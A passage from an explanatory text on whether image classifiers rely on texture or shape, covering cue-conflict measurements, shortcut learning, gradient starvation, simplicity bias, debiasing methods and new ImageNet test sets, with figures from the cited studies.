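A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct class among its top five answers for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images. When the researchers trained and tested it on repainted images, its accuracy fell to 10.0%, which confirms that the repainting had removed most of the local cues. A full ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images still reached 79.0% on them, and its shape bias was 81%, compared with 22% after training on ordinary images. The same design can therefore learn to prefer texture or shape,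 depending on its training images.

Training on repainted images transferred better to ordinary images than the reverse. The ordinary ResNet-50 had a top-five accuracy of only 16.4% on repainted images. The network trained on repainted images reached 82.6% on ordinary ones, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary network. A third network, trained on both kinds of image and then again on ordinary ones, was slightly more accurate on ImageNet than the ordinary network, with a top-one accuracy of 76.7% against 76.1%.

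A network that preferred shape could still depend on fine detail. The network trained on repainted images was more accurate than the ordinary one under almost every distortion Geirhos and colleagues tested, but less accurate on blurred pictures. They suggest that paintings contain unusually strong high frequencies and that the network had come to depend on sharp edges.

A larger comparison supports this finding. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. They measured what share of its accuracy each network kept on pictures containing only their lowest frequencies. The ordinary network, with a shape bias of 0.21, kept 63% on average. A network trained partly on repainted images had a shape bias of 0.81 but kept only 56%. Jo and Bengio's radial filter, which deletes high frequencies,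 could therefore expose a weakness in a network that scores high on shape bias.

Gavrikov and Keuper also compared shape bias with accuracy on ImageNet and two closely related test sets. Across the 48 networks, higher shape bias went with lower accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.76). The correlation was −0.98 among networks trained to resist adversarial examples and −0.60 among the others. The researchers note that this does not prove causation, but anyone who picked a ResNet-50 from this collection by its ordinary test score would tend to pick one biased towards texture. A network trained on an extra 100 million Flickr images had the same shape bias as the ordinary one, so more data did not necessarily increase shape bias.

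### What the ratio leaves out

All these comparisons rely on a ratio, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, explain why that is a problem. Suppose one network names the shape in 8% of the conflict images and the texture in 2%, and another names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, since

8 / (8 + 2) = 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.8.

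The first network can hardly recognise anything in these images, while the second always recognises one of the two cues. A network's shape bias can also rise because it has become worse at recognising textures, even if it is no better at recognising shapes.

Engineers often store a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, but using too few bits damages the network. Kim and colleagues reduced the precision of several ResNets step by step from 32 bits to 2. On the conflict images, the networks' preference for shape increased as their ImageNet accuracy fell. In separate tests of shape and texture, they got worse at both.

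The conflict images are also hard to recognise, as Geirhos and colleagues themselves noted in 2018. When Kim and colleagues let ordinary convolutional networks output any ImageNet class, the outputs matched the shape 4% of the time, the texture 21%, and neither about three quarters of the time, on average. Restricting the outputs to a preselected list of classes raised the shape and texture figures to 20% and 30%. The shape bias calculated from these averages therefore rose from 16% to 40%, although the networks and the images were the same.

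People also have trouble with the images. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify either the shape or the texture, and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. Part of the human preference for shape may therefore arise because the textures were hard to identify.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found further problems with the images and the procedure:

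- The transferred textures often contain colours and pieces of contour, so an answer that matches the texture picture need not be based on texture.
- Style transfer also covers the background, so the texture fills the whole picture while the object fills only part of it.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to think of shape.

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Doshi, Konkle and colleagues removed the texture from the background of the conflict images but left it on the object. Shape bias rose substantially across 86 networks, by about as much as training on repainted images had raised it. The networks themselves had not changed, so their original scores partly reflected how much of the picture the texture covered.

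Kim and colleagues propose to test the two cues on separate images. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. They then made images that contain only the relevant cue. A network ranks all its labels for each image, and its sensitivity to a cue is

(1/*N*) Σ_*i* 1/*r*_*i*,

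where *r*_*i* is the rank of the correct label for image *i*. A correct first choice counts as 1, a correct second choice as 1/2, and a correct label in hundredth place as 1/100. Texture accounted for 0.49 of an ordinary ResNet-50's total sensitivity, which is almost an even split. On the conflict images, the same network's preference for texture was 0.77. Among 32 ResNet-50 networks with different training, the more accurate ones on ImageNet tended to be more sensitive to both cues.

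The new measure has its own weakness because its shape and texture images come from different classes. If hourglasses are harder to recognise than strawberries for some unrelated reason, the network will seem less sensitive to shape. Unlike in the original experiment, the two cues never compete in these images. The test therefore shows how well a network can use each cue when the other is missing, but not which one it would follow if they conflicted.

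### Removing one cue at a time

A network that classifies by texture when texture and shape conflict may still not need texture. In ordinary photographs of cats, the fur and the outline both indicate a cat, so a network that usually uses the fur may be nearly as accurate with the outline alone. Burgert and colleagues therefore measured reliance on a cue by removing it from ordinary photographs and recording the loss of accuracy.

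The study altered 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, in four ways. To suppress texture, it applied a filter that smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges. To disrupt overall shape, it cut each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the squares, and to disrupt local shape it did the same with a six-by-six grid. To remove colour, it converted the pictures to black and white. The pictures were 224 pixels wide, so the large squares were about 75 pixels across and the small ones about 37.

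Twenty people viewed the pictures for 200 milliseconds each, and nobody saw more than one version of the same picture. They chose their answers from a list of names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. "Modern training" means a newer training method that alters the training images in more varied ways. ConvNeXtV2 is a recent convolutional network, and EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 are smaller or older ones.

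| Viewer | Texture smoothed | Large squares shuffled | Small squares shuffled | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 93% | 95% | 65% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 89% | 87% | 24% | 99% |
| MobileNetV3 | 76% | 80% | 22% | 86% |
| Vision transformer | 92% | 93% | 64% | 98% |
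| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

The standard ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy after smoothing but only 28% after the small, 37-pixel squares were shuffled. If it recognised objects mainly by texture, smoothing should have hurt it most and shuffling should have done little harm, since a square of fur is still fur wherever it is. The network must have needed structures too large to fit in one small square, such as a dog's muzzle together with its eyes. But it kept 83% when the large squares were shuffled, so it depended much less on how such structures fit together into a whole animal. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relied on local shape.

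The result is strong evidence against the view that standard networks use little besides texture, but weaker evidence that texture hardly matters to them, because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the fine variation in a picture, while shuffling small squares left less than a quarter of the original edge structure. The network might have lost much more than 20% of its accuracy if the filter had removed all the texture. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares, which could mislead a network even if it did not need the original structure. People lost only 2% of their accuracy after smoothing, so the standard network relied on fine surface detail more than they did.

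Modern training raised the ResNet50's score on small shuffled squares from 28% to 62% without changing its design. This improvement may be narrower than it appears, because some modern training methods erase or mix parts of the pictures, which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge resembles shuffling. CLIP came closest to people on every alteration except the removal of colour, where EfficientNet was slightly closer. This similarity does not prove that CLIP recognises objects as people do.

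Burgert and colleagues repeated the tests with ResNet50 networks they had trained on medical images and aerial photographs. The medical networks depended more on colour and the aerial ones more on texture. Fields and residential areas have no characteristic outline, so a network that classifies them by texture may be using the right property.

People in the table kept 97% of their accuracy with the large squares shuffled, so they hardly needed the arrangement of the squares either. A single large square can show a dog's whole face, which is enough to choose "dog" from 16 categories. To find out whether a network can use the arrangement of parts, researchers therefore need pictures in which the parts alone do not give the answer.

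### The same sixteen pieces in two arrangements

Doshi and colleagues made pairs of pictures, with both pictures in a pair made of the same 16 square pieces. In one pair, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

An image generator of the diffusion type produced them. Such a generator starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a written description. The researchers gave it two descriptions at once:

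1. At each step, the generator worked out how to change the picture to make it look more like the first animal.
2. It rearranged the 16 pieces into the second order and worked out how to make that picture look more like the second animal.
3. It moved the second set of changes back into the first order and added the two sets together.
4. It applied the combined change and went on to the next step.

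The final set has 72 pairs and nine categories, all of them animals. A network scores a point only if it names both pictures in a pair correctly:

configural shape score = (1/*N*) Σ_*i* 1[*f*(*x*_*i*) = *y*_*i* and *f*(*x*′_*i*) = *y*′_*i*],

where *x*_*i* and *x*′_*i* are the two pictures in pair *i*, *y*_*i* and *y*′_*i* are their labels, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Guessing at random among nine animals gives a score of 1/81, or 1.2%.

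A classifier that uses only the contents of the pieces, not their order, must give the same answer to both pictures. The correct answers differ, so it can never get both right and scores zero. Unlike shape bias, this score cannot increase merely because a network gets worse at recognising textures.

A classifier could still use the seams, where different pieces meet in the two pictures, as a shortcut. Doshi and colleagues tested for this with BagNets, which can see small areas that cross a seam. Three BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, or one to four pairs out of 72. The seams therefore provide very little useful information, at least to networks of this kind.

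The 86 networks scored from close to chance to nearly human level. An ordinary ResNet50 scored 16.7%. The most informative comparison is between two vision transformers of the same size, one trained on images with class labels and the other, SigLIP, trained to match images with text, much like CLIP.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Configural shape score | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on labels | 76.35% | 23.61% | 17 of 72 |
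| SigLIP | 74.96% | 77.78% | 56 of 72 |

The two networks differ by 1.4 percentage points on ImageNet and by 54 points on the rearranged pieces, where the network with the lower ImageNet accuracy scores higher. With only 72 pairs, chance can change a score by several points, but not by 54. Both networks have high ImageNet accuracy, and nobody could tell from those results that only one of them can usually identify an animal from the arrangement of its parts.

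The comparison does not isolate the cause of the difference, because the networks had different training images as well as different training objectives. SigLIP's images may have included many more drawings and paintings. The test pictures look like paintings in black on a grey background, so a network trained only on photographs might fail on them because of their style.

Doshi and colleagues also obtained the models' classifications in different ways. They compared SigLIP's output with the names of the categories, while the other transformer classified images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which they then grouped into the nine animals. This difference cannot explain all the high scores, because DINOv2, a transformer that learned from images without labels or text, scored 61.1% and was also tested through an ImageNet classifier.

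Two further experiments support the view that sensitivity to the arrangement of parts distinguishes the networks. In the first, Doshi and colleagues restricted attention, the mechanism by which a transformer exchanges information between the small squares into which it cuts a picture. DINOv2's score dropped sharply when they limited attention in its middle layers to squares at most one or two places apart. The score hardly changed when they blocked only this short-range exchange. DINOv2 therefore depended on exchange between squares more than two places apart, although some of these squares lie within the same puzzle piece. The transformer trained on labels depended less on long-range exchange.

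The second experiment compared the networks' internal responses to 180 pairs of pictures. Some pairs had the same pieces but showed different animals, and others had different pieces but showed the same animal. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another high-scoring image-text model, pictures with the same pieces produced the most similar responses. By the final layers, pictures of the same animal produced the most similar responses, and having the same pieces no longer made a difference. In ResNet50, pictures with the same pieces produced the most similar responses throughout the network.

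Training on repainted images or adversarial examples greatly raised networks' shape bias but had little to no effect on their configural shape score. These networks may have learned to ignore texture while still recognising small pieces of contour. Across all 86 networks, the two measures were moderately correlated (*r* = 0.64), so a high shape bias is only a rough guide to whether a network uses the arrangement of parts.

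A high configural shape score shows that a network can use the arrangement of parts when nothing else separates the answers, but not that it relies on arrangement in ordinary photographs, where fur, faces and outlines all indicate the same label. Even so, the scores of SigLIP and DINOv2 are hard to reconcile with the strong claim in its general form. These networks can recognise a wolf in one arrangement of a set of pieces and an elephant in another, which no rule based only on texture or colour could do.

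### Image-text training and silhouettes

CLIP and SigLIP may have done better because learning from text leads networks to rely on shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested this on a version of TinyImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet, in which shapes and textures conflict. Standard networks mostly followed texture, while networks trained with guidance from language relied much more on shape. Part of this shift could come from weaker recognition of texture, as with the original conflict images. Networks can also develop a preference for shape without text. Kim and colleagues, using their separate shape and texture images, found this preference in DINOv2, which learns from images alone, as well as in OpenCLIP, an open reconstruction of CLIP.

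Newer systems called vision-language models combine an image network with a language model and can answer questions about a picture in words. *BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) tested 26 of them on silhouettes, which contain no texture, colour or background. It used objects from five existing datasets and added 1,160 characters from the Pokémon games. Each model had to name the object in the full-colour picture and in the silhouette.

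The models' accuracy usually fell, sometimes by a large amount. On silhouettes from 100 ImageNet classes, Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 84.6% to 17.1%. The table gives the seven commercial models' results on the Pokémon characters.

| Model | Full colour | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.0% | 49.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.2% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.2% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 53.1% |
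| GPT-4o mini | 49.3% | 8.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 46.9% | 7.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.6% | 27.4% |

The effect of removing texture varied in Baranwal and colleagues' figures, although they describe a universal collapse. Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well on silhouettes as on colour pictures. Sixteen open-weight models averaged 47.5% on full-colour pictures of thin objects and 46.5% on their silhouettes. On ImageNet classes, the same models' average fell from 41.4% to 6.2%.

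One reason for the difference is that some categories are much easier to recognise from their outlines than others. The birds in one of the datasets belong to 200 species, many with nearly the same body shape, and no model recognised a single silhouette from 137 of them. Plumage is part of what distinguishes such species, so a model that needs it to tell them apart is not relying on a superficial cue. Baranwal and colleagues give only one human benchmark, about 70% for dedicated fans on the first generation of Pokémon, so it is unclear how much accuracy people would lose on the other datasets.

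Some errors suggest that models guess when they cannot interpret an outline. First-generation Pokémon make up 19.6% of the characters but 79.2% of open-weight models' wrong answers to silhouettes. These are the best-known characters and presumably the most common in the training data. But the same pattern could arise if a model processes the shape correctly and the character's name was rare in its training data.

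Baranwal and colleagues found that open-weight models with 26 billion parameters identified Pokémon silhouettes barely more accurately than those with 1 billion, and concluded that the failure is architectural. However, the open-weight models averaged only 4.8% on Pokémon even in colour. Their accuracy could not fall much further, so their silhouette scores are weak evidence about their use of shape. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 53.1%, which also shows that the task is not beyond vision-language models in general. The researchers reduced every silhouette to at most 200 pixels on its longer side, and acknowledge that the low resolution may have caused some errors.

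The models in *BareBones* date from 2025 or earlier, and their scores may not apply to later ones. Silhouettes also remove more than texture: they lack an object's inner contours, such as the line of a mouth or the edge of a folded wing, and they look unlike most pictures. A model can therefore fail on them because the style is unfamiliar, even if it recognises the same object by its shape in a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues saw this weakness in their own silhouette test.

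## Why training takes up some cues and not others

When texture and shape conflicted, a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs mostly classified images by texture, but the same design learned to classify them mostly by shape when trained on repainted photographs. The ordinary photographs also contained shape cues that the network could have learned. Part of the explanation is that training adjusts a network strongly when its answers are wrong or uncertain and hardly at all when they are confidently right, whatever cues those answers are based on.

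### How a cue reduces the pressure to learn more

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy. For each training image, the network assigns a probability *p* to the correct label, and the loss for that image is

*L* = −ln *p*.

The loss is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, and it approaches zero as *p* approaches 1. Each training step changes the network's numbers slightly, in the direction that reduces the total loss fastest.

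Take 10,000 pictures of ships and trucks. Suppose that the blue-edge rule is right for 9,800 of them and wrong for 200, and that the hull gives the right answer for all 10,000. With two classes, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)), where *m* is the network's score in favour of the correct label. If the network began to use the hull, *m* would rise by the same small amount on every picture. The total loss would then fall at the rate

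Σ_*i* (1 − *p*_*i*),

summed over all the pictures. This sum measures the pressure to learn the hull. The table follows it through three stages, in none of which the network uses the hull.

| Stage | *p* on the 9,800 pictures | *p* on the 200 exceptions | Average loss | Pressure to learn the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 5,000 |
| After learning the blue edge | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.098 | 392 |
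| After also memorising the exceptions | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 10 |

Learning the edge removes 92% of the pressure on the network to keep learning, and memorising the exceptions removes nearly all the rest. A little pressure always remains, but the network would by then learn the hull very slowly.

The calculation does not explain why the network would learn the edge first. Before training, the pressure to learn the edge is (9,800 − 200) × 0.5 = 4,800, slightly less than the 5,000 for the hull, so the edge needs some other advantage. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that a network initially learns the cue faster if

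β_cue (2α − 1) > β_core,

where the two β's are the strengths of the cue and the core feature in the input, and α is the share of images in which the cue agrees with the label. For the blue edge, α is 0.98, so it needs to be only about 4% stronger than the hull.

Researchers call this loss of pressure "gradient starvation", a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates it with two nearly identical sets of points in a plane. In one set, a small shift lets horizontal position alone separate the classes. A network trained on that set ignored vertical position, while a network trained on the other set used both.

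In the starvation account, a network keeps the cue because learning slowed too early. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) describes a case that this does not fully explain. A simple model could use either a cue that was sometimes wrong or a feature that always predicted the label. Its training loss fell to about 10⁻⁹, so training had not stalled, but the model still used the cue where it worked and overfitted to the remaining examples. The paper attributes this to the kind of rule that training converges on. Training a linear model with cross-entropy leads towards the rule that gets every training example right with the widest margin, which keeps the nearest examples as far as possible from the dividing line. A cue with large values can provide a wide margin even if it is sometimes wrong.

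The cue that dominates early in training may not dominate later. Li and colleagues tracked networks as they trained on coloured handwritten digits in two classes. The networks learned the colour quickly at the start, but the digit itself later became dominant. The researchers also report that randomness in the data can keep the shortcut dominant.

Training on a cue can also leave a network with poorer features for the real task. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, blended a small handwritten digit into the corner of CIFAR-10 pictures, matching the digit to the class in most training pictures. They trained some blocks of a network's layers on these pictures and others on pictures with random digits, then compared the errors on clean test pictures. Early layers contributed to the errors mainly by encoding the digit, while later layers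 did so mainly by losing features that would have been useful without it. No single block accounted for the whole effect.

### Ignoring a harder feature that predicts just as well

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how strong a network's preference for simple features can be. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight cuts needed to separate the classes with it. A simple feature was positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut was enough. In a complex feature, the two classes alternated in five bands along a line, so separating them took four cuts.

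One dataset had 50 features, one simple and 49 complex, and each predicted the label perfectly on its own. After training networks on this dataset, the researchers shuffled the values of chosen features among the examples, so that those features no longer carried information about the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex features at once made no difference to their answers and barely changed their confidence. The result was the same with 249 complex features. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the networks reached 100% accuracy, which shows that they could learn the complex ones.

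Margin width cannot explain this result, because a rule that combined all the features would have had a much wider margin than the one the networks learned. The two studies used different kinds of task, and neither explanation seems to cover both.

Shah and colleagues then repeated the test with images. Each image showed a handwritten zero above a CIFAR-10 car, or a one above a truck. Four standard convolutional networks classified them with 100% accuracy using only the digit, and replacing the vehicle had no effect. Yet when one of these networks was trained on the vehicles alone, it told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

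If the two classes were called "car" and "truck", the network would have perfect test accuracy and no generalisation gap without having learned anything about vehicles. The experiment also supports Jo and Bengio's suspicion that relying on cues makes networks vulnerable to adversarial changes. When the researchers looked for a single small change that would mislead a network on any of these pictures, 99.3% of the change fell on the digit.

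In a third dataset, the simple feature predicted the label with 95% accuracy, while each of the complex features, now with seven bands, predicted it perfectly. Small networks still relied only on the simple feature, so they scored just 94.0% to 94.9% on the ordinary test, despite reaching 98.4% to 99.9% in training. They could reach 100% when the simple feature was absent.

These datasets make the choice between cues starker than it is in photographs, where the shape of a ship and the water around it are not separate numbers or separate halves of a picture. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that researchers had shown the extreme form of the bias on semi-synthetic data, where features are easier to define. Even on such data, the bias may not be inevitable. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*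 (2026) used the same pictures of digits and vehicles and, with a method based on the strongest components of a network, found networks that do use the vehicle.

In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), 207 people learned to sort eight drawings of bugs into "good" and "bad". A single feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of the drawings, and the other two were exceptions. Both people and networks showed a bias towards simple rules, so a preference for simplicity does not by itself distinguish learners that have concepts from those that don't.

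### Choosing among cues of equal value

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images in which several cues always agreed, so any one of them was enough for a perfect score. One dataset contained simple figures on a black background. Colour, size, shape and orientation each took three values, and in the training images they always varied together. The researchers then tested the networks on figures with every combination of these values, scoring the answers once for each cue. A network that used only colour would score 100% for colour and 33.3%, the level of guessing, for each of the other cues.

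Researchers trained a fully connected network, a 20-layer residual network and a vision transformer, each ten times from different starting values. All three scored near 100% for colour. The residual network also picked up some of the other cues, in the order size, shape and orientation. When they stopped colour from predicting the label, size took its place.

To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues estimated how complex each cue is. They trained residual networks of different widths to label the figures by one cue at a time, and recorded how many adjustable numbers a network needed to get the training error below 1%:

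| Cue | Adjustable numbers needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

One explanation is that simple rules correspond to far more settings of a network's parameters than complex rules do, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. Researchers tested this by starting networks near a solution based on shape, size or orientation and training them again. The further a network started from that solution, the more it drifted towards using colour.

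Scimeca and colleagues measured complexity with the same kind of network whose choices they wanted to explain, so the table partly repeats the finding that residual networks learn colour easily. The other two network designs also strongly preferred colour, which suggests that the preference is not peculiar to residual networks. On faces, networks used ethnicity most, then gender, then age, but none of these explained their perfect accuracy on images where all three agreed. Scimeca and colleagues conclude that the networks probably also used a cue that nobody had labelled.

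### Predictivity and availability

Cues in real data rarely predict the label equally well. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) therefore varied two properties of a feature separately. Predictivity is how often the feature indicates the right label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input, for instance because it has a large amplitude or covers many pixels.

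They generated examples from two hidden numbers, *z*_s for the shortcut and *z*_c for the core feature. Each tended to be positive in one class and negative in the other, and its predictivity was the probability that its sign matched the class. The network received 100 numbers calculated as

*x* = *a*_s *w*_s *z*_s + *a*_c *w*_c *z*_c,

where *w*_s and *w*_c are random directions, and *a*_s and *a*_c set the availability of the two features.

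Even an ideal classifier would rely partly on the less reliable feature, because it adds some information. Hermann and colleagues therefore calculated how closely a network's answers followed each feature, compared this with an ideal classifier, and counted only the excess use of the less reliable feature as bias.

When two features were each 90% predictive, networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was made 64 times as available, networks were biased towards it even though it was only 85% predictive. This bias grew with the number of layers. Linear networks were relatively free of it, but a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

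Hermann and colleagues derived that a very wide network with one such layer should be more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of *a* × μ, where μ is the average distance of the hidden number from zero and increases with predictivity. At 90% predictivity μ is 1.28, and at 85% it is 1.04. By this formula, the network should be more sensitive to the less reliable feature once that feature is about 1.24 times as available as the other. The formula gives the direction of the bias but not its practical size, and it depends on several approximations.

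The researchers found the same effect in images. They trained a ResNet18 to classify pictures of a circle and a square, where each shape's colour gave evidence about the label. The network relied on the larger shape's colour even when the smaller shape's colour was more reliable. They then used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. They kept the birds 99% predictive of the label and made the background increasingly predictive. Accuracy rose on birds against the usual background and fell sharply on birds against the wrong one, by far more than it would have for an ideal classifier. Networks recognised more of the birds on the wrong background when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background.

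Outside controlled data, a cue's availability can be hard to separate from how often it agrees with the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability in trained models and found that it was higher for a shortcut that agreed with the label more often.

### Telling a cue that is present from one in use

A network can encode a cue without relying on it. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues studied this in *ICON decomposition* (2026), using photographs of skin lesions. They trained ten networks after inserting an artefact that looks like the view through a microscope lens into some of the melanoma images, with the share of altered images ranging from 0% to 90% across the networks.

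Researchers often look for such a cue with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the cue from a network's internal values. A successful probe shows only that the values contain information about the cue, and that information can come from another feature that is correlated with it. Suppose a network recognises melanoma perfectly and ignores the artefact. Researchers probe it with 100 images, 50 of which show melanoma, and the artefact appears in 45 of those 50 and in no others. A probe that predicted the artefact whenever the network detected melanoma would be right for 95 of the 100 images.

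ICON instead asks how much of the variation in a layer's values each concept explains once the other concepts and the diagnosis are taken into account. When two of them could explain the same variation, it gives the credit to the one with the stronger contribution. In the networks' final outputs, the microscope artefact's importance rose from about 0% to 43% as its share in the training images increased. (These are shares of the importance given to nine artefacts and nine diagnoses, so they do not measure lost accuracy.)

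The early layers encoded the artefact even in the network trained without it, because the artefact was visible in the images used for the examination. Later layers of that network filtered it out, but it remained prominent through to the output in a network trained with the artefact in 40% of melanomas.

Rane and colleagues then made the artefact increasingly common among the melanomas used to examine the first network. ICON's figure stayed below 1% in the last two layers, while the linear probe's rose to as much as 12%. They ran a similar test on the network trained with the artefact in 40% of melanomas, using images with a timestamp that had never appeared in training. ICON's figure for the timestamp was again below 1%, although the timestamp often appeared together with the microscope.

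Neither artefact was available in training to the networks with near-zero results, so those results show that the method avoids false alarms, not that a network ignored a useful cue. The gradual increase across the ten networks is better evidence that uptake depends on how closely a cue is tied to the label. ICON also found no substantial shortcut among 30 candidate concepts in a network that estimates age from brain scans, but it found that sex was one in a network that identifies binge drinkers.

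ICON is a linear method, so it can miss a cue that a network encodes nonlinearly. In simulations with known answers, it was clearly more accurate than seven other methods in the internal layers, but one of the seven did slightly better at the final output.

### Changing what training rewards

If the loss leads networks to cues, a different loss might lead them elsewhere. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, first trained a very small network that could learn only simple rules. They then trained a large network, multiplying its loss on each image by

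*w* = 1 − *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the small network gave to the correct label. Images that a simple rule could classify therefore counted for little. The researchers tested this on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, after adding a short red line to 30% of the pictures in one class and a blue line to 30% in the other. Ordinary networks did badly when the colours were swapped in the test. With the new weights, they did about equally well with the usual lines, swapped lines or none, at a small cost in ordinary accuracy.

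The method needs enough images without the cue. If every ship had a blue edge and no truck did, all the images would be easy for the small network, and the weights would not favour any that could help the large network learn about hulls. The method may also give less weight to images that are easy for a good reason, such as zebras with clear stripes.

A more radical change is to make the network model the whole image. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given an image. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained diffusion models to learn the probability of an image given its label. To classify an image, they added noise to it, had the model predict the noise under each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest error. Learning only the background of a bird photo isn't enough for this task, because the model has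 to account for the bird as well.

The table compares it with ordinary training. In Waterbirds and CelebA, the hard test is the worst-scoring combination of label and cue. The task in CelebA is to recognise blond hair, and few of the men are blond. The hard test in Camelyon is images from a new hospital, and in FMoW it is the worst-scoring region in later satellite images.

| Dataset | Ordinary test, standard training | Ordinary test, generative | Hard test, standard training | Hard test, generative |
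|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |

On CelebA, the generative classifier was slightly less accurate on the ordinary test but 19 points better on the hard one, so the two objectives seem to have produced different rules. The results for Waterbirds and FMoW are less clear evidence, because the improvement on the hard test was about what the researchers would have expected from the higher accuracy on the ordinary test. The image models were also much larger than the standard networks, but larger standard networks did not do better on Waterbirds.

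An experiment on online comments also supports the explanation based on the loss. Li, Kumar and Pathak measured how strongly individual examples still influenced a model during training. In the standard classifier, the influence of examples where the cue worked soon vanished, and the influence of examples where it failed eventually declined too. Neither declined in the generative classifier. The generative classifier scored 8 points higher than the standard one on the worst-scoring group of comments, but its ordinary accuracy was almost 11 points lower.

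In a simulation where the core feature became less consistent within each class, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one on both kinds of test. Classifying images this way also takes too much computation to be practical at present, since the model must process several noisy copies of every picture for each possible label.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* tested a change that needed fewer resources, using a language model whose weights stayed fixed. In the explicit version, training also rewarded the image network for treating two classes as similar when their written descriptions were similar. In the implicit version, the researchers inserted part of the language model between the image network and its final classifier and kept the usual loss.

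Both versions helped when hair colour was correlated with gender in the training pictures. Accuracy on women without blond hair, a group missing from those pictures, rose from 27.7% to 47.7% with explicit guidance and 53.8% with implicit guidance. But when the researchers gave each CIFAR-10 class its own colour tint, accuracy on the shortcut test rose only from 16.5% to 18.2% and 18.5%, where guessing would give 10%. On Waterbirds, the better version raised accuracy on water birds over land from 12.5% to only 20.2%, compared with almost 97% on land birds over land.

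## The objection that test accuracy predicts accuracy on new kinds of image

Networks can learn superficial cues, but someone who trusts test scores could question how much this matters, because on many new test sets the networks with the best original scores are again the best. If those scores came only from cues that the training and test images share, they should be a poor guide to accuracy on images from elsewhere, where the cues may be missing. This suggests that the scores measure something more general than familiarity with one source. Hoeffding's inequality cannot explain this pattern, since its guarantee covers only images from the original source.

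### New test sets made by the original procedure

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the steps that had produced the old ones. For ImageNet, they proceeded as follows:

1. They collected candidate pictures from Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the original images.
2. They showed crowd workers grids of 48 pictures and asked them to select every picture that contained a given object. At least ten workers saw each picture.
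3. They calculated each picture's selection frequency, the share of workers who selected it. They also measured this for some of the original validation images.
4. For each class, they picked ten new pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the original images, and removed any with wrong labels.

This gave 10,000 new images. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the larger collection that the dataset came from, and two of the researchers labelled them.

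Every classifier was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but their ranking hardly changed. The classifiers included random features and Fisher vectors, which are older methods that do not use deep networks.

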